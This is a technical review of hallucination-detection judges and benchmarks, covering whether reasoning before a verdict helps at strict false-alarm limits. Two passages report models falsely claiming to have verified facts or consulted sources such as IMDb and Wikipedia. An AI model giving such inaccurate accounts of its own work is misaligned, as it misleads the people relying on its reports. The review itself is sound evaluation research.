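*ToolHACE*, the October 2026 test set for assistants that call outside tools, comes closer to that test, although on a different task. The judge gets the user's question, the output of a tool such as a weather service, and the assistant's final answer. It has to mark the unsupported words and choose one of five labels: a correct answer, a contradiction of the tool's output, an unsupported addition, an omission, or an offer to do something that no available tool can do.

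The few-shot prompt adds five fixed examples, one for each label, none of them from the conversation being judged. In one, an answer about college basketball gets a team and a year wrong. In another, an answer about token balances includes an unsolicited offer of a portfolio report. The table shows average F1 in percent, first for marking the right words and then for labelling the whole answer. A marked passage counts as correct only if its overlap with the true passage is at least 75% of the text the two cover together.

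| Judge | Words, zero-shot | Words, few-shot | Label, zero-shot | Label, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.79 | 66.10 | 64.95 | 63.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.51 | 63.55 | 64.50 | 55.25 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 67.84 | 67.15 | 65.90 | 63.56 |

The examples made almost no difference to GPT-4o and slightly lowered both of Kimi's scores. GPT-5.4-mini lost nine points on the labels, the only large loss. No model lost more than two points for marking words. These published scores don't support the written analysis in *ToolHACE*, which says that examples sharply reduce the scores for marking words and leave the labels about the same.

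At least part of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than poor judgement. With examples in the prompt, the models often repeated the tool call or the tool's output in their replies, which broke the required format. A stricter output format might therefore recover some of the lost points.

The zero-shot prompt also left little for the examples to add. It already defines every type of error in detail and illustrates a contradiction with a wrong team name and a wrong year, which is almost the same as the basketball example. But it puts invented names, amounts and dates under the label for offers that no tool can fulfil, while the dataset labels such unsupported content as an addition. A judge that follows the prompt exactly will therefore mislabel some answers, and one example per label is unlikely to correct that.

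Fine-tuning helped far more than examples in the prompt. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model trained on the dataset's 37,135 training examples, scored 78.95 for marking words and 95.40 for the labels. Some of that advantage may come from learning how the dataset was made. Software or a language model created most of the errors by altering a correct answer or the tool's output, and the same process produced the training and test sets. The researchers found and removed one giveaway, which was that 99% of the answers with an impossible offer ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like".

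The origin of the examples also mattered in training. After training on RAGTruth, which has human labels but covers other kinds of text, the same small model scored only 44.28 for marking words, well below GPT-4o's score without any examples. However, it scored 72.00 for labelling whole answers, better than all three prompted judges. Labels from another task seem to help more with detecting whether an answer contains an error than with finding the exact words that are wrong.

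On these results, examples from other items helped much less than examples from the same source. GPT-4o gained 13.6 points on FaithBench but almost nothing on ToolHACE. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because ToolHACE used five examples instead of nine, mostly artificial errors instead of natural ones, and F1 instead of balanced accuracy. Examples from other items can also help more than they helped GPT-4o on ToolHACE, as they did for most of the judges that Seo and colleagues tested. Self-generated examples, like those of the Amsterdam team, take even less work to obtain, but they lack the unusual feature of FaithJudge's examples, a person's record of the mistakes that other models made about the same document.

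## Reasoning before the verdict, and its effect on false alarms

In the FaithBench tests, labelled examples made judges flag more texts, including sound ones. Asking for reasoning can do the same, but early experiments rarely showed it because most reported a single score for each prompt. HaluEval reported only accuracy, which reasoning lowered on questions and raised on summaries. In *Reasoning's Razor*, from October 2025, Chegini and colleagues at Apple also measured recall at a fixed false positive rate. Reasoning usually made a judge more accurate overall, but when the judge could wrongly flag only 1% of sound answers, it caught fewer hallucinations with reasoning than without.

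### Ten judges with reasoning on and off

Each test item consists of a question, a source text and an answer, and the judge decides whether the source supports the answer. The items come from six datasets: HaluEval; RAGTruth; CovidQA and PubMedQA, which contain medical questions; FinanceBench, which covers company filings; and DROP, whose questions require steps such as counting or subtraction.

Five of the ten judges are ordinary models and three are reasoning models. The other two, called Lynx, are versions of Llama-3 that other researchers fine-tuned to detect hallucinations.

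The prompt contains no labelled examples. It contains instructions for the judge to fail an answer that contradicts the source or adds to it, and to pass one that is merely incomplete. The reasoning version adds "Show your reasoning" and a request for bullet points before the verdict. Chegini and colleagues turned off thinking in the reasoning models by inserting an empty thinking block before the reply. With or without reasoning, the score is the probability of the verdict FAIL.

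The paper mostly quotes its results on unsafe text. These are its results for hallucinations, in percent:

| Judge | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 5%, no reasoning | Recall at 5%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 58.0 | 55.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 14.6 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.2 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 20.9 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
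| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7 | 79.1 | 46.1 | 28.2 | 59.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.8 | 80.3 | 46.1 | 38.0 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7 | 83.8 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| K2-Think | 83.1 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 81.4 | 85.0 | 51.3 | 35.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Lynx-8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
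| Lynx-70B | 76.4 | 86.5 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

Reasoning raised accuracy for every judge except the smallest, but it lowered recall at the 1% false-alarm limit for all ten judges, by 1 to 18 points. At a 5% limit, the disadvantage mostly disappeared, and half of the judges did better with reasoning.

Reasoning made Lynx-8B, the fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, better at ranking texts overall but worse at catching hallucinations when few false alarms were allowed. With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 82.9% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 17.3% of the sound answers. (The paper doesn't give these two rates for the run without reasoning.) When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until only 1% of sound answers were flagged, recall fell to 35.4%, compared with 46.5% without reasoning. The AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was higher with reasoning,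 at 87.6% against 84.3%.

The 11-point gain in Lynx-8B's accuracy is probably a poor guide to how much a prompt can improve accuracy. Lynx's developers trained it to reason before giving a verdict, so switching the reasoning off means using it in a way it wasn't trained for. The largest gain among the ordinary models was 5.9 points.

The averages also depend heavily on HaluEval, which supplies about two-thirds of the answers, because Chegini and colleagues weight the datasets by size. If all six datasets count equally, reasoning first still lowers Lynx-8B's recall at the 1% limit by about ten points, from 32.5% to 22.7%. But QwQ-32B loses only one point, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 30% with or without reasoning. For these two reasoning models, the loss in the table comes largely from HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT was prompted to write.

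### What the limit means for 10,000 answers

Suppose a company checks 10,000 answers, of which 3% are hallucinated. There are 300 hallucinated answers and 9,700 sound ones. With Lynx-8B's rates, reasoning and the default threshold give:

correct flags = 0.829 × 300 ≈ 249

false flags = 0.173 × 9,700 ≈ 1,678

precision = 249 / (249 + 1,678) ≈ 13%

The next table adds the stricter settings.

| Setting | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | False flags | Precision |
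|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 249 | 51 | 1,678 | 13% |
| Reasoning, 5% limit | 182 | 118 | 485 | 27% |
| No reasoning, 5% limit | 177 | 123 | 485 | 27% |
| Reasoning, 1% limit | 106 | 194 | 97 | 52% |
| No reasoning, 1% limit | 139 | 161 | 97 | 59% |

If a reviewer spends one minute on each flag, checking the flags takes 32 hours in the first setting and just under four in the last. The first setting catches 110 more hallucinations, with about 14 extra false flags for each. That tradeoff may be acceptable for medical advice, but it is a bad one if every flag makes the system write the answer again, which is the drawback Chegini and colleagues have in mind.

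At the 1% limit, the judge catches 33 more hallucinations without the reasoning, for the same number of false flags, and replies faster. At the 5% limit, leaving out the reasoning makes almost no difference.

A live system would probably not match these figures exactly, because the 1% thresholds were set using the same answers that produced the scores. Four of the six datasets also contain only 500 sound answers each, so a 1% limit allows only five false alarms in each, and a few unusual scores can shift the threshold a lot.

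### Why a higher threshold removes so many correct flags

Chegini and colleagues traced the problem to the judge's confidence. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probabilities of the two verdicts. In one example from the safety tests, the probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. When they averaged the scores over many false alarms, including some from hallucination checks by Llama-3-8B, the average climbed steadily towards certainty in the wrong verdict.

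Some of that climb comes from how the answers were selected. An answer counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 0.5, so the average over false alarms must also end above 0.5. The selection doesn't explain why the scores end so close to 1. In the safety tests, most of the fine-tuned judge's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9 when it reasoned, while many were between 0.3 and 0.7 when it didn't. QwQ-32B's scores on the hallucination datasets moved to the extremes in the same way.

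Suppose a judge that reasons before its verdict wrongly flags 30 of 1,000 sound answers, all with a score of 0.999, while a judge that answers at once wrongly flags 100, with scores spread between 0.5 and 0.95. The first judge raises fewer false alarms, but limiting them to no more than ten requires a threshold above 0.999, which also removes every correct flag with a score of 0.999 or less. For the second judge, a threshold of about 0.9 may be enough, and all the correct flags above 0.9 are kept.

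The real results are less extreme, since Lynx-8B kept 35.4% recall at the 1% limit. Its threshold still separated some false flags from correct ones, but removing 94% of the false flags also removed 57% of the correct ones.

Two later studies of safety filters found similar behaviour. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning filter's scores were practically zero or one, and the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that reasoning changed a small filter's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs. On the rest, the reasoning supported a verdict the filter would have given anyway, which would explain why confidence grows whether or not the verdict is right.

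However, reasoning did more than that in Apple's experiment. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453 false alarms. Reasoning can correct many mistakes, but the remaining ones can still have scores too high for a threshold to remove.

### The CovidQA exception and averaging the scores

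Chegini and colleagues write that accuracy and strict recall conflict across all models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions, the clearest being CovidQA. The table shows QwQ-32B's results on each dataset, in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | False positive rate at default threshold, reasoning | Recall at 1%, no reasoning | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
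| CovidQA | 85.1 | 94.8 | 2.4 | 26.6 | 70.6 |
| HaluEval | 84.8 | 86.1 | 5.9 | 66.2 | 45.9 |
| FinanceBench | 60.2 | 89.5 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| RAGTruth | 83.6 | 77.8 | 23.0 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| PubMedQA | 89.6 | 83.7 | 27.6 | 54.0 | 23.6 |
| DROP | 54.7 | 80.4 | 31.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 |

On CovidQA, reasoning raised recall at the 1% false positive limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the judge's low false positive rate. At the default threshold, it wrongly flagged only 12 of the 500 sound answers, so it had to drop seven false flags to meet the limit. On PubMedQA it had to drop 133, and recall fell sharply.

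The other two reasoning models and the two larger Qwen models also did better on CovidQA with reasoning, but the three smaller ordinary models and both Lynx models did worse. Reasoning therefore seems to help at a strict limit when the judge is strong and the dataset offers few chances for false alarms.

Measuring recall only at the 1% limit on false alarms can also miss a large benefit from reasoning. On FinanceBench, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy by 29 points, probably because many answers about company accounts need a calculation. Recall at the 1% limit was poor with or without reasoning, but at the 5% limit it was 53.4% with reasoning and 19.0% without. For checking financial answers, reasoning is the better choice unless the limit on false alarms is extremely tight.

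Chegini and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, running the judge in both modes and averaging the two scores. For example, if a sound answer scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.30 without, and a hallucinated one scores 0.99 and 0.90, the reasoning scores are identical but the averages are 0.645 and 0.945. For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, averaging gave 79.2% recall at the 1% limit, better than either mode alone. The extra run adds little delay because it produces only a verdict.

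They report that averaging matched or beat the better mode on every hallucination dataset, though they show this for only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Averaging was less dependable in their safety tests, where two of the five ordinary models had lower average recall at the 1% limit with averaged scores than with no reasoning. The method also needs token probabilities, which many vendors withhold.

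Chegini and colleagues also improved results by telling the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a stated percentage certain, though they tried this only on safety texts. With reasoning on and the percentage set at 90%, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset. Runs without reasoning gained less from the instruction but still did better overall at the strict limit.

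### Planning the check before carrying it out

A more elaborate approach splits the reasoning into stages. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses three prompts for each text, which in turn ask the judge to plan how to check it, carry out the plan step by step, and conclude with Yes or No. A two-sentence description of the task accompanies the prompts. Zhao and Zhang, who first released the method in November 2025, report that it beats asking the judge directly on accuracy and F1.

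They don't report recall or false positive rates, but these follow from the published scores because each test set contains equal numbers of hallucinated and sound texts. If A is accuracy, then:

recall = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

false positive rate = recall + 1 − 2A

The next table shows the results of these formulas. Each cell gives the percentage for the direct question, then for the staged prompts. The questions, dialogue turns and summaries come from HaluEval. The maths items are problems that may have no answer. In the contradiction test, the judge compares two texts.

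| Judge and task | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions | 59.3 → 66.5 | 20.5 → 70.5 | 2.0 → 37.5 |
| GPT-3.5, questions with passage | 65.3 → 82.3 | 44.5 → 73.0 | 14.0 → 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5, dialogue | 66.0 → 69.3 | 57.5 → 89.0 | 25.5 → 50.5 |
| GPT-3.5, summaries | 55.8 → 69.2 | 14.5 → 59.5 | 3.0 → 21.0 |
| GPT-3.5, maths problems | 59.5 → 81.5 | 42.0 → 75.5 | 23.0 → 12.5 |
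| GPT-3.5, contradictions | 64.0 → 87.0 | 30.7 → 87.3 | 2.7 → 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, questions | 70.3 → 70.5 | 49.0 → 74.0 | 8.5 → 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, dialogue | 71.8 → 72.5 | 86.5 → 92.5 | 43.0 → 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, summaries | 66.5 → 67.5 | 41.0 → 55.0 | 8.0 → 20.0 |

The staged prompts hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions, but they made it flag far more answers, both true and false. If 3% of answers were hallucinated, its precision would fall from 15% to 6%. Its F1 rose from 62.2% to 71.5%, so an engineer who looked only at F1 would think the judge had clearly improved.

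GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions rose by seven points, but its false positive rate went from 2% to 37.5%. The staged prompts corrected 112 of its 400 verdicts but made 83 correct ones wrong.

In the GPT-3.5 row without a passage, reasoning mainly made the judge more likely to call any answer false. In the row with HaluEval's passage about the question, reasoning raised recall and lowered the false positive rate, so the judge got better at telling false answers from true ones. The maths problems show the same improvement, and there the prompt also contains everything the judge needs.

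Two of the mistakes that Zhao and Zhang print show how reasoning from memory goes wrong. One question was which Lindsey Stirling video had 1.3 million views after a day, and the correct answer was "Shatter Me". The judge noted that the video now has over 280 million views and concluded that the answer was false. In the other case, the judge had to check the role that the actor Gaten Matarazzo played in *Priscilla, Queen of the Desert*. Although it had no means of verifying anything, it wrote that "upon verification" he had not appeared in the show, and rejected the correct answer.

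On some tasks, part of the gain comes from the task description rather than the reasoning. When Zhao and Zhang added only the description, GPT-3.5's accuracy on summaries rose from 55.8% to 65.3%, and adding the reasoning stages raised it to 69.2%. On contradictions, the description accounted for 19 of the 23 points gained. On questions and maths problems, the whole gain came from the reasoning.

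A plain request to reason step by step did worse than the staged version. The plain request lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions from 59.3% to 54.0%, made little difference on dialogue and summaries, and helped only on maths problems and contradictions.

Zhao and Zhang also tested GPT-3.5 on 200 items each from three of Apple's datasets. With staged prompts, its false positive rate was 4% on CovidQA, 12% on FinanceBench and 23% on PubMedQA. QwQ-32B's rates with reasoning were 2.4%, 12.4% and 27.6%. Two very different models raised few false alarms on CovidQA and many on PubMedQA, which suggests that the CovidQA exception depends as much on the dataset as on the judge.

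### Explanations, thinking modes and effort

Newer judges may gain less from being asked to reason. Si, Wang and colleagues (*FaithLens*, December 2025) tested ten leading models on 12 datasets for checking whether a claim agrees with a document. For another experiment, they changed the prompt to ask for an explanation before the verdict. They report that this had "little to no effect" on the verdicts, but they don't publish the scores.

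In the same study, turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode raised its average macro-F1 from 76.8 to 84.4, with gains on all 12 datasets. It also raised the cost of checking about 1,200 claims from $0.80 to $1.20. A short explanation evidently does not have the same effect as a long stretch of trained reasoning. Several of the ten models, such as o3, also reason before they answer by default, so asking them for an explanation adds little reasoning.

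Macro-F1 doesn't measure performance at a strict limit on false alarms, so the result doesn't contradict Apple's. It does suggest that turning on a thinking mode is a better way to improve average accuracy on documents than asking for an explanation. Thinking can have a similar effect on recall without a document. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that it made judges catch more invented entities and say "uncertain" less often.

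Weaker judges may still need to write out their reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which covers the grading of answers in general, found that weaker models often became much less consistent on hard comparisons when told to give only a verdict. A few of the best models stayed stable or improved slightly.

More reasoning may add very little once a model already reasons. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol at low and high reasoning effort in September 2026. The model rated, from 1 to 5, how faithfully short texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian expressed a list of facts. The researchers had rated the same texts themselves. Weighted kappa is an agreement score that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

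| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, 540 texts | 0.700 | 0.744 |
| Same rating as the human, 540 texts | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| Weighted kappa, 108 further texts | 0.750 | 0.739 |
| Same rating as the human, 108 further texts | 71.3% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning tokens, 540 texts | 35,596 | 75,536 |

At high effort, the model reasoned twice as much but gave 87.8% of the 540 texts the same rating as before. It agreed with people slightly more on the larger set and slightly less on the smaller one, where its ratings matched theirs on two fewer texts. Kochelka and colleagues had refined the prompt on the same 540 texts, but with another model.

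Even high effort used only about 140 tokens per text, so the task may have been too simple to need more. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the effort. Claude Opus 5 at low effort agreed with the human ratings better than GPT-5.6 Sol did at either effort setting, with a kappa of 0.776 on the larger set and 0.755 on the smaller one.

### Requiring every run to agree

Users who can't see token probabilities can still reduce false alarms by asking the judge several times and acting only if it flags the text every time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the education company MagicSchool does this with judges that check for things like student safety, tone and factual accuracy. Most of the judges run up to three, four or five times on a text, and the text goes to an analyst only if it fails every time. The system stops as soon as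 the text passes, so a sound text usually needs little more than one call.

With the instructions unchanged, voting over three runs instead of using one cut the number of flags by about 40% on average for the three judges on which the company tested this. Nearly all the flags before the changes were false, so most of those removed were probably false alarms. The company's larger figures, a 99% drop in false flags and a rise in precision from 0.6% to 49%, also reflect new instructions and different models for some judges. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new instructions contributed most.

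A 40% cut is small compared with what independent errors would produce. If a judge wrongly flagged a sound text 10% of the time, three independent runs would all flag it only 0.1% of the time. The judge evidently tends to repeat its mistakes on the same text. A different model is a better check on such mistakes. When the company had a second model review 140,000 earlier failures, it confirmed only 6% of them.

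Requiring all three runs to flag a hallucination also means missing some real ones. If each run has an independent 80% chance of catching a hallucination, all three will catch it only 51% of the time. MagicSchool's judges caught all 570 serious failures after the changes, but the company wrote those cases to be unmistakable, so the result is little evidence of how well the judges catch subtle errors. For factual accuracy, the judge closest to hallucination detection, the company chose a single run.

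## When the answer being checked was itself written step by step

Developers often prompt a model to reason before answering because this makes the answer more likely to be right, but it can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. They had four open models answer questions with and without reasoning, then ran eight detectors that used no outside evidence on the answers. Reasoning reduced performance most for the two detectors that prompt a model to assess the answer.

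### The prompts and the detectors

Each of the reasoning prompts is a short instruction without worked examples:

- Zero-shot chain of thought tells the model to think step by step.
- Least-to-most asks which subproblems the model must solve first, so that it can solve them one at a time and combine the results.
- Minimum reasoning path asks for several steps with as many basic operations as possible in each, which should keep the chain short.

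The answering models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose thinking the researchers could switch off. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, PopQA (which covers many obscure subjects), HaluEval and TruthfulQA, and summarised CNN/Daily Mail articles. Cheng and colleagues took only the questions and correct answers from HaluEval, leaving out the false answers that ChatGPT had written.

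One of the detectors, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), relies on agreement between repeated answers, because a model that is guessing tends to change its answer when asked again. Cheng and colleagues had the model answer each question 20 more times, with some randomness, and tested two ways of comparing the new answers with the original. One uses a small trained model to look for contradictions. The other prompts a language model to judge whether each new answer supports the original. If six of the 20 new answers support it and 14 don't, the hallucination score is 14/20, or 0.7.

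A simpler method is stated certainty, in which a follow-up prompt has the model report how sure it is of its answer, for example on a rating scale or from the viewpoint of a third person. This takes one extra call instead of 20, but it depends entirely on the model's assessment of its own work.

The other detectors compute scores instead of asking a model for its judgment. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and Sharpness adjusts those probabilities using activity inside the model. LLM-Check calculates one score from the model's internal states and another from its attention, the weights it gives to earlier words. EigenScore measures agreement between 15 sampled answers by comparing their internal representations.

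### More right answers, weaker detection

Step-by-step reasoning did improve the answers. Zero-shot chain of thought raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, measured by text matching, from 30.3% to 36.6% on HaluEval, from 30.3% to 35.1% on PopQA and from 79.4% to 81.6% on TriviaQA. The DeepSeek model gained 10, 6 and 1 percentage points on the same three datasets.

Cheng and colleagues also labelled answers by their similarity in meaning to the correct one. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HaluEval rose from 39.9% to 77.4% with zero-shot chain of thought but fell to 38.9% with least-to-most prompting. The wording of the answers probably affected these labels, so the averages below use only the labels based on text matching.

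On TruthfulQA, the DeepSeek model's truthfulness score fell from 56.2% to 21.2% with zero-shot chain of thought, while Mistral's rose slightly. One such drop doesn't establish that reasoning makes models less truthful. Yu, Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) and found no matched comparison in which a specific change improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability.

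The next table gives each detector's average AUROC, in percent, for the three ordinary models on TriviaQA, PopQA and HaluEval. The last column shows how often AUROC fell across all published combinations of model, dataset, label type and reasoning prompt, except those using TruthfulQA.

| Detector | No reasoning | Zero-shot chain of thought | Share of combinations where AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
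| Stated certainty | 66.7 | 60.6 | 78% |
| SelfCheckGPT, with a prompt | 73.4 | 68.5 | 71% |
| Sharpness | 70.4 | 67.7 | 71% |
| Perplexity | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67% |
| SelfCheckGPT, with a trained model | 68.7 | 66.9 | 58% |
| LLM-Check, internal states | 60.2 | 60.2 | 55% |
| EigenScore | 66.9 | 69.2 | 50% |
| LLM-Check, attention | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43% |

AUROC fell in 440 of the 726 combinations with published results, or 61%. Cheng and colleagues count 768 combinations, which would make the share 57%, but they published no stated-certainty results for 42 of them.

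The damage is less general than the paper's title suggests. Stated certainty lost six points and SelfCheckGPT with a prompt lost five, but the two detectors based on token probability lost less than three, and EigenScore improved. SelfCheckGPT with a prompt was the best of the eight detectors without reasoning, but EigenScore overtook it once reasoning was added, and SelfCheckGPT's lead over plain perplexity shrank from three points to less than one.

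The size of the answering model seems to matter for SelfCheckGPT. The average AUROC of its prompt-based version fell from 70.7% to 61.9% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but rose slightly, from 70.0% to 70.7%, on those of Llama-3.1-70B. Stated certainty still fell on the larger model's answers, from 67.6% to 59.8%. On Mistral's answers, stated certainty had little room to fall, because it scored only 60.3% without reasoning. Prompt-based SelfCheckGPT also had little room to fall on news summaries, where it scored between 51% and 56% without reasoning.

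One TriviaQA question asks for Walter Matthau's first film. Under least-to-most prompting, a model gave a wrong answer and attributed it to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it had consulted neither. Its stated certainty could rise from 0.2 to 1.0 as a result. The correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in three of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore and one of the 20 sampled for SelfCheckGPT. Repeated sampling can therefore still reveal some uncertainty that is missing from the model's own rating.

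### Why the signals shrink

Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning makes a model more confident in its final answer, whether or not the answer is right. They first saw this in multiple-choice tests. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad exam, zero-shot chain of thought raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6%. The entropy of its answer probabilities, which is high when a model spreads probability over several options, fell by more than half. But the probabilities became less useful for detecting wrong answers, with AUROC falling from 80.0% to 76.1%. A judge that reasons before its verdict can become overconfident in the same way.

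Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the explanation more directly, using models that answer questions about images. Such a model has usually stated its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer. The final answer then repeats earlier text, so it gets a high probability even if it is wrong. Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same final answer.

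The score measures how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For one model on 3,900 questions, it was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised the score back to 0.475, while masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. In a maths test, masking random words did a lot of damage, so the method works less cleanly when every step of the reasoning matters.

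The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the inflated confidence. Welch and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence, probably because harder questions need more of it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues mathematically that confidence should rise as a model reasons longer about one question, if it settles on an answer at the start and then only adds support for it. Both can be true, because Welch and colleagues compared reasoning lengths across different questions.

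The evidence on stated certainty is mixed. Welch and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the signal. With reasoning, this signal got much worse on questions about pet breeds, hardly changed on general-knowledge questions and improved on maths. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that long reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence, so answers given with 70% confidence were closer to being right 70% of the time. Ordinary models also improved after seeing three examples of long reasoning. The kind of reasoning may explain the difference. Reasoning that considers alternatives and raises doubts gives a model grounds for a lower rating, whereas Cheng and colleagues' short prompts may mostly produce arguments for one answer.

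### Are the remaining errors just harder to spot?

Reasoning may also correct the mistakes that are easy to detect and leave the hard ones. This would lower AUROC, though a smaller number of mistakes wouldn't by itself. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 95% on 40 obvious mistakes and 65% on 60 subtle ones has an overall AUROC of 77%. If reasoning corrects all the obvious mistakes, the AUROC drops to 65%, although the detector works as well as before on the remaining mistakes.

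This probably contributes to the losses in Cheng and colleagues' study, but is unlikely to be the only cause. On TriviaQA, with answers labelled by similarity in meaning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy barely changed with reasoning, from 85.6% to 85.2%. Yet the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT with a prompt fell from 59.4% to 53.0%, and that of stated certainty from 58.8% to 54.8%. Reasoning may still have changed which answers were wrong, by correcting some and spoiling others.

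Welch and colleagues' masking experiment is a cleaner test because it keeps the answers fixed, which means harder errors can't explain the recovery it produced. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also compared detection on identical answers with and without the preceding reasoning. Detection relied on the internal states of the model Qwen3-8B, and including the reasoning sometimes made it worse. Both experiments support the idea that reasoning obscures the signal, but neither tested a detector that works by prompting a model for its judgment.

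### Giving the reasoning to a separate judge

In Cheng and colleagues' study, the answering model rated its own certainty, and no detector had outside evidence. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested separate models as judges, also without outside evidence. All the answers came from models that had reasoned first. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and replied "certain" or "uncertain" without reasoning first.

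The table shows recall and false positive rates calculated from the published results on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. "Uncertain" counts as a flag. Each cell gives the rate for the answer alone, then for the answer with its reasoning.

| Answering model | Judge | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% |
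| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 77% → 9% | 26% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83% → 13% | 6% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% → 37% | 8% → 22% |

Every judge accepted many more wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, the stronger answering model, when it also saw the model's reasoning. GPT-4o caught 83% of these wrong answers when it saw only the answers, but just 13% when it also saw the reasoning.

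Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes make good use of reasoning. Claude's accuracy on Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but this is weak support for their conclusion because 77% of those answers were wrong, so flagging more of them tends to raise accuracy. Claude's false positive rate also rose, from 9% to 44%, and its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%.

Judges' verdicts also depend on how well the reasoning reads. In another test on Qwen3-8B's answers, Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant sentences, including one about the Earth's orbit, before the reasoning. GPT-4o then accepted 18.4% of the answers instead of 48.6%. Putting the same sentences after the reasoning lowered its acceptance rate only to 39.2%.

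For factual questions, then, it is usually safer to show a judge the answer without the reasoning behind it. This is harder when a model rates its own answer, because it has just written the reasoning. When Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to judge their own answers straight after giving them, the models accepted about as many answers as when they acted as separate judges that could see the reasoning.

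Some researchers instead build detectors to examine the reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) presents RACE, which checks the reasoning and answer together and did better overall than the detectors it was compared with. However, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that many detectors of this general kind get much of their signal from the final answer, so a high score doesn't prove that a detector can recognise bad reasoning.

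*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of outside evidence. Each question describes one of two similar scientists and includes a fact that rules out the other. On the same Llama-3.1-8B answers, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 58.0%, while MiniCheck, a small trained checker that could read the scientists' profiles, reached 80.9%. A version of MiniCheck that contrasted the two candidates reached 98.7%.

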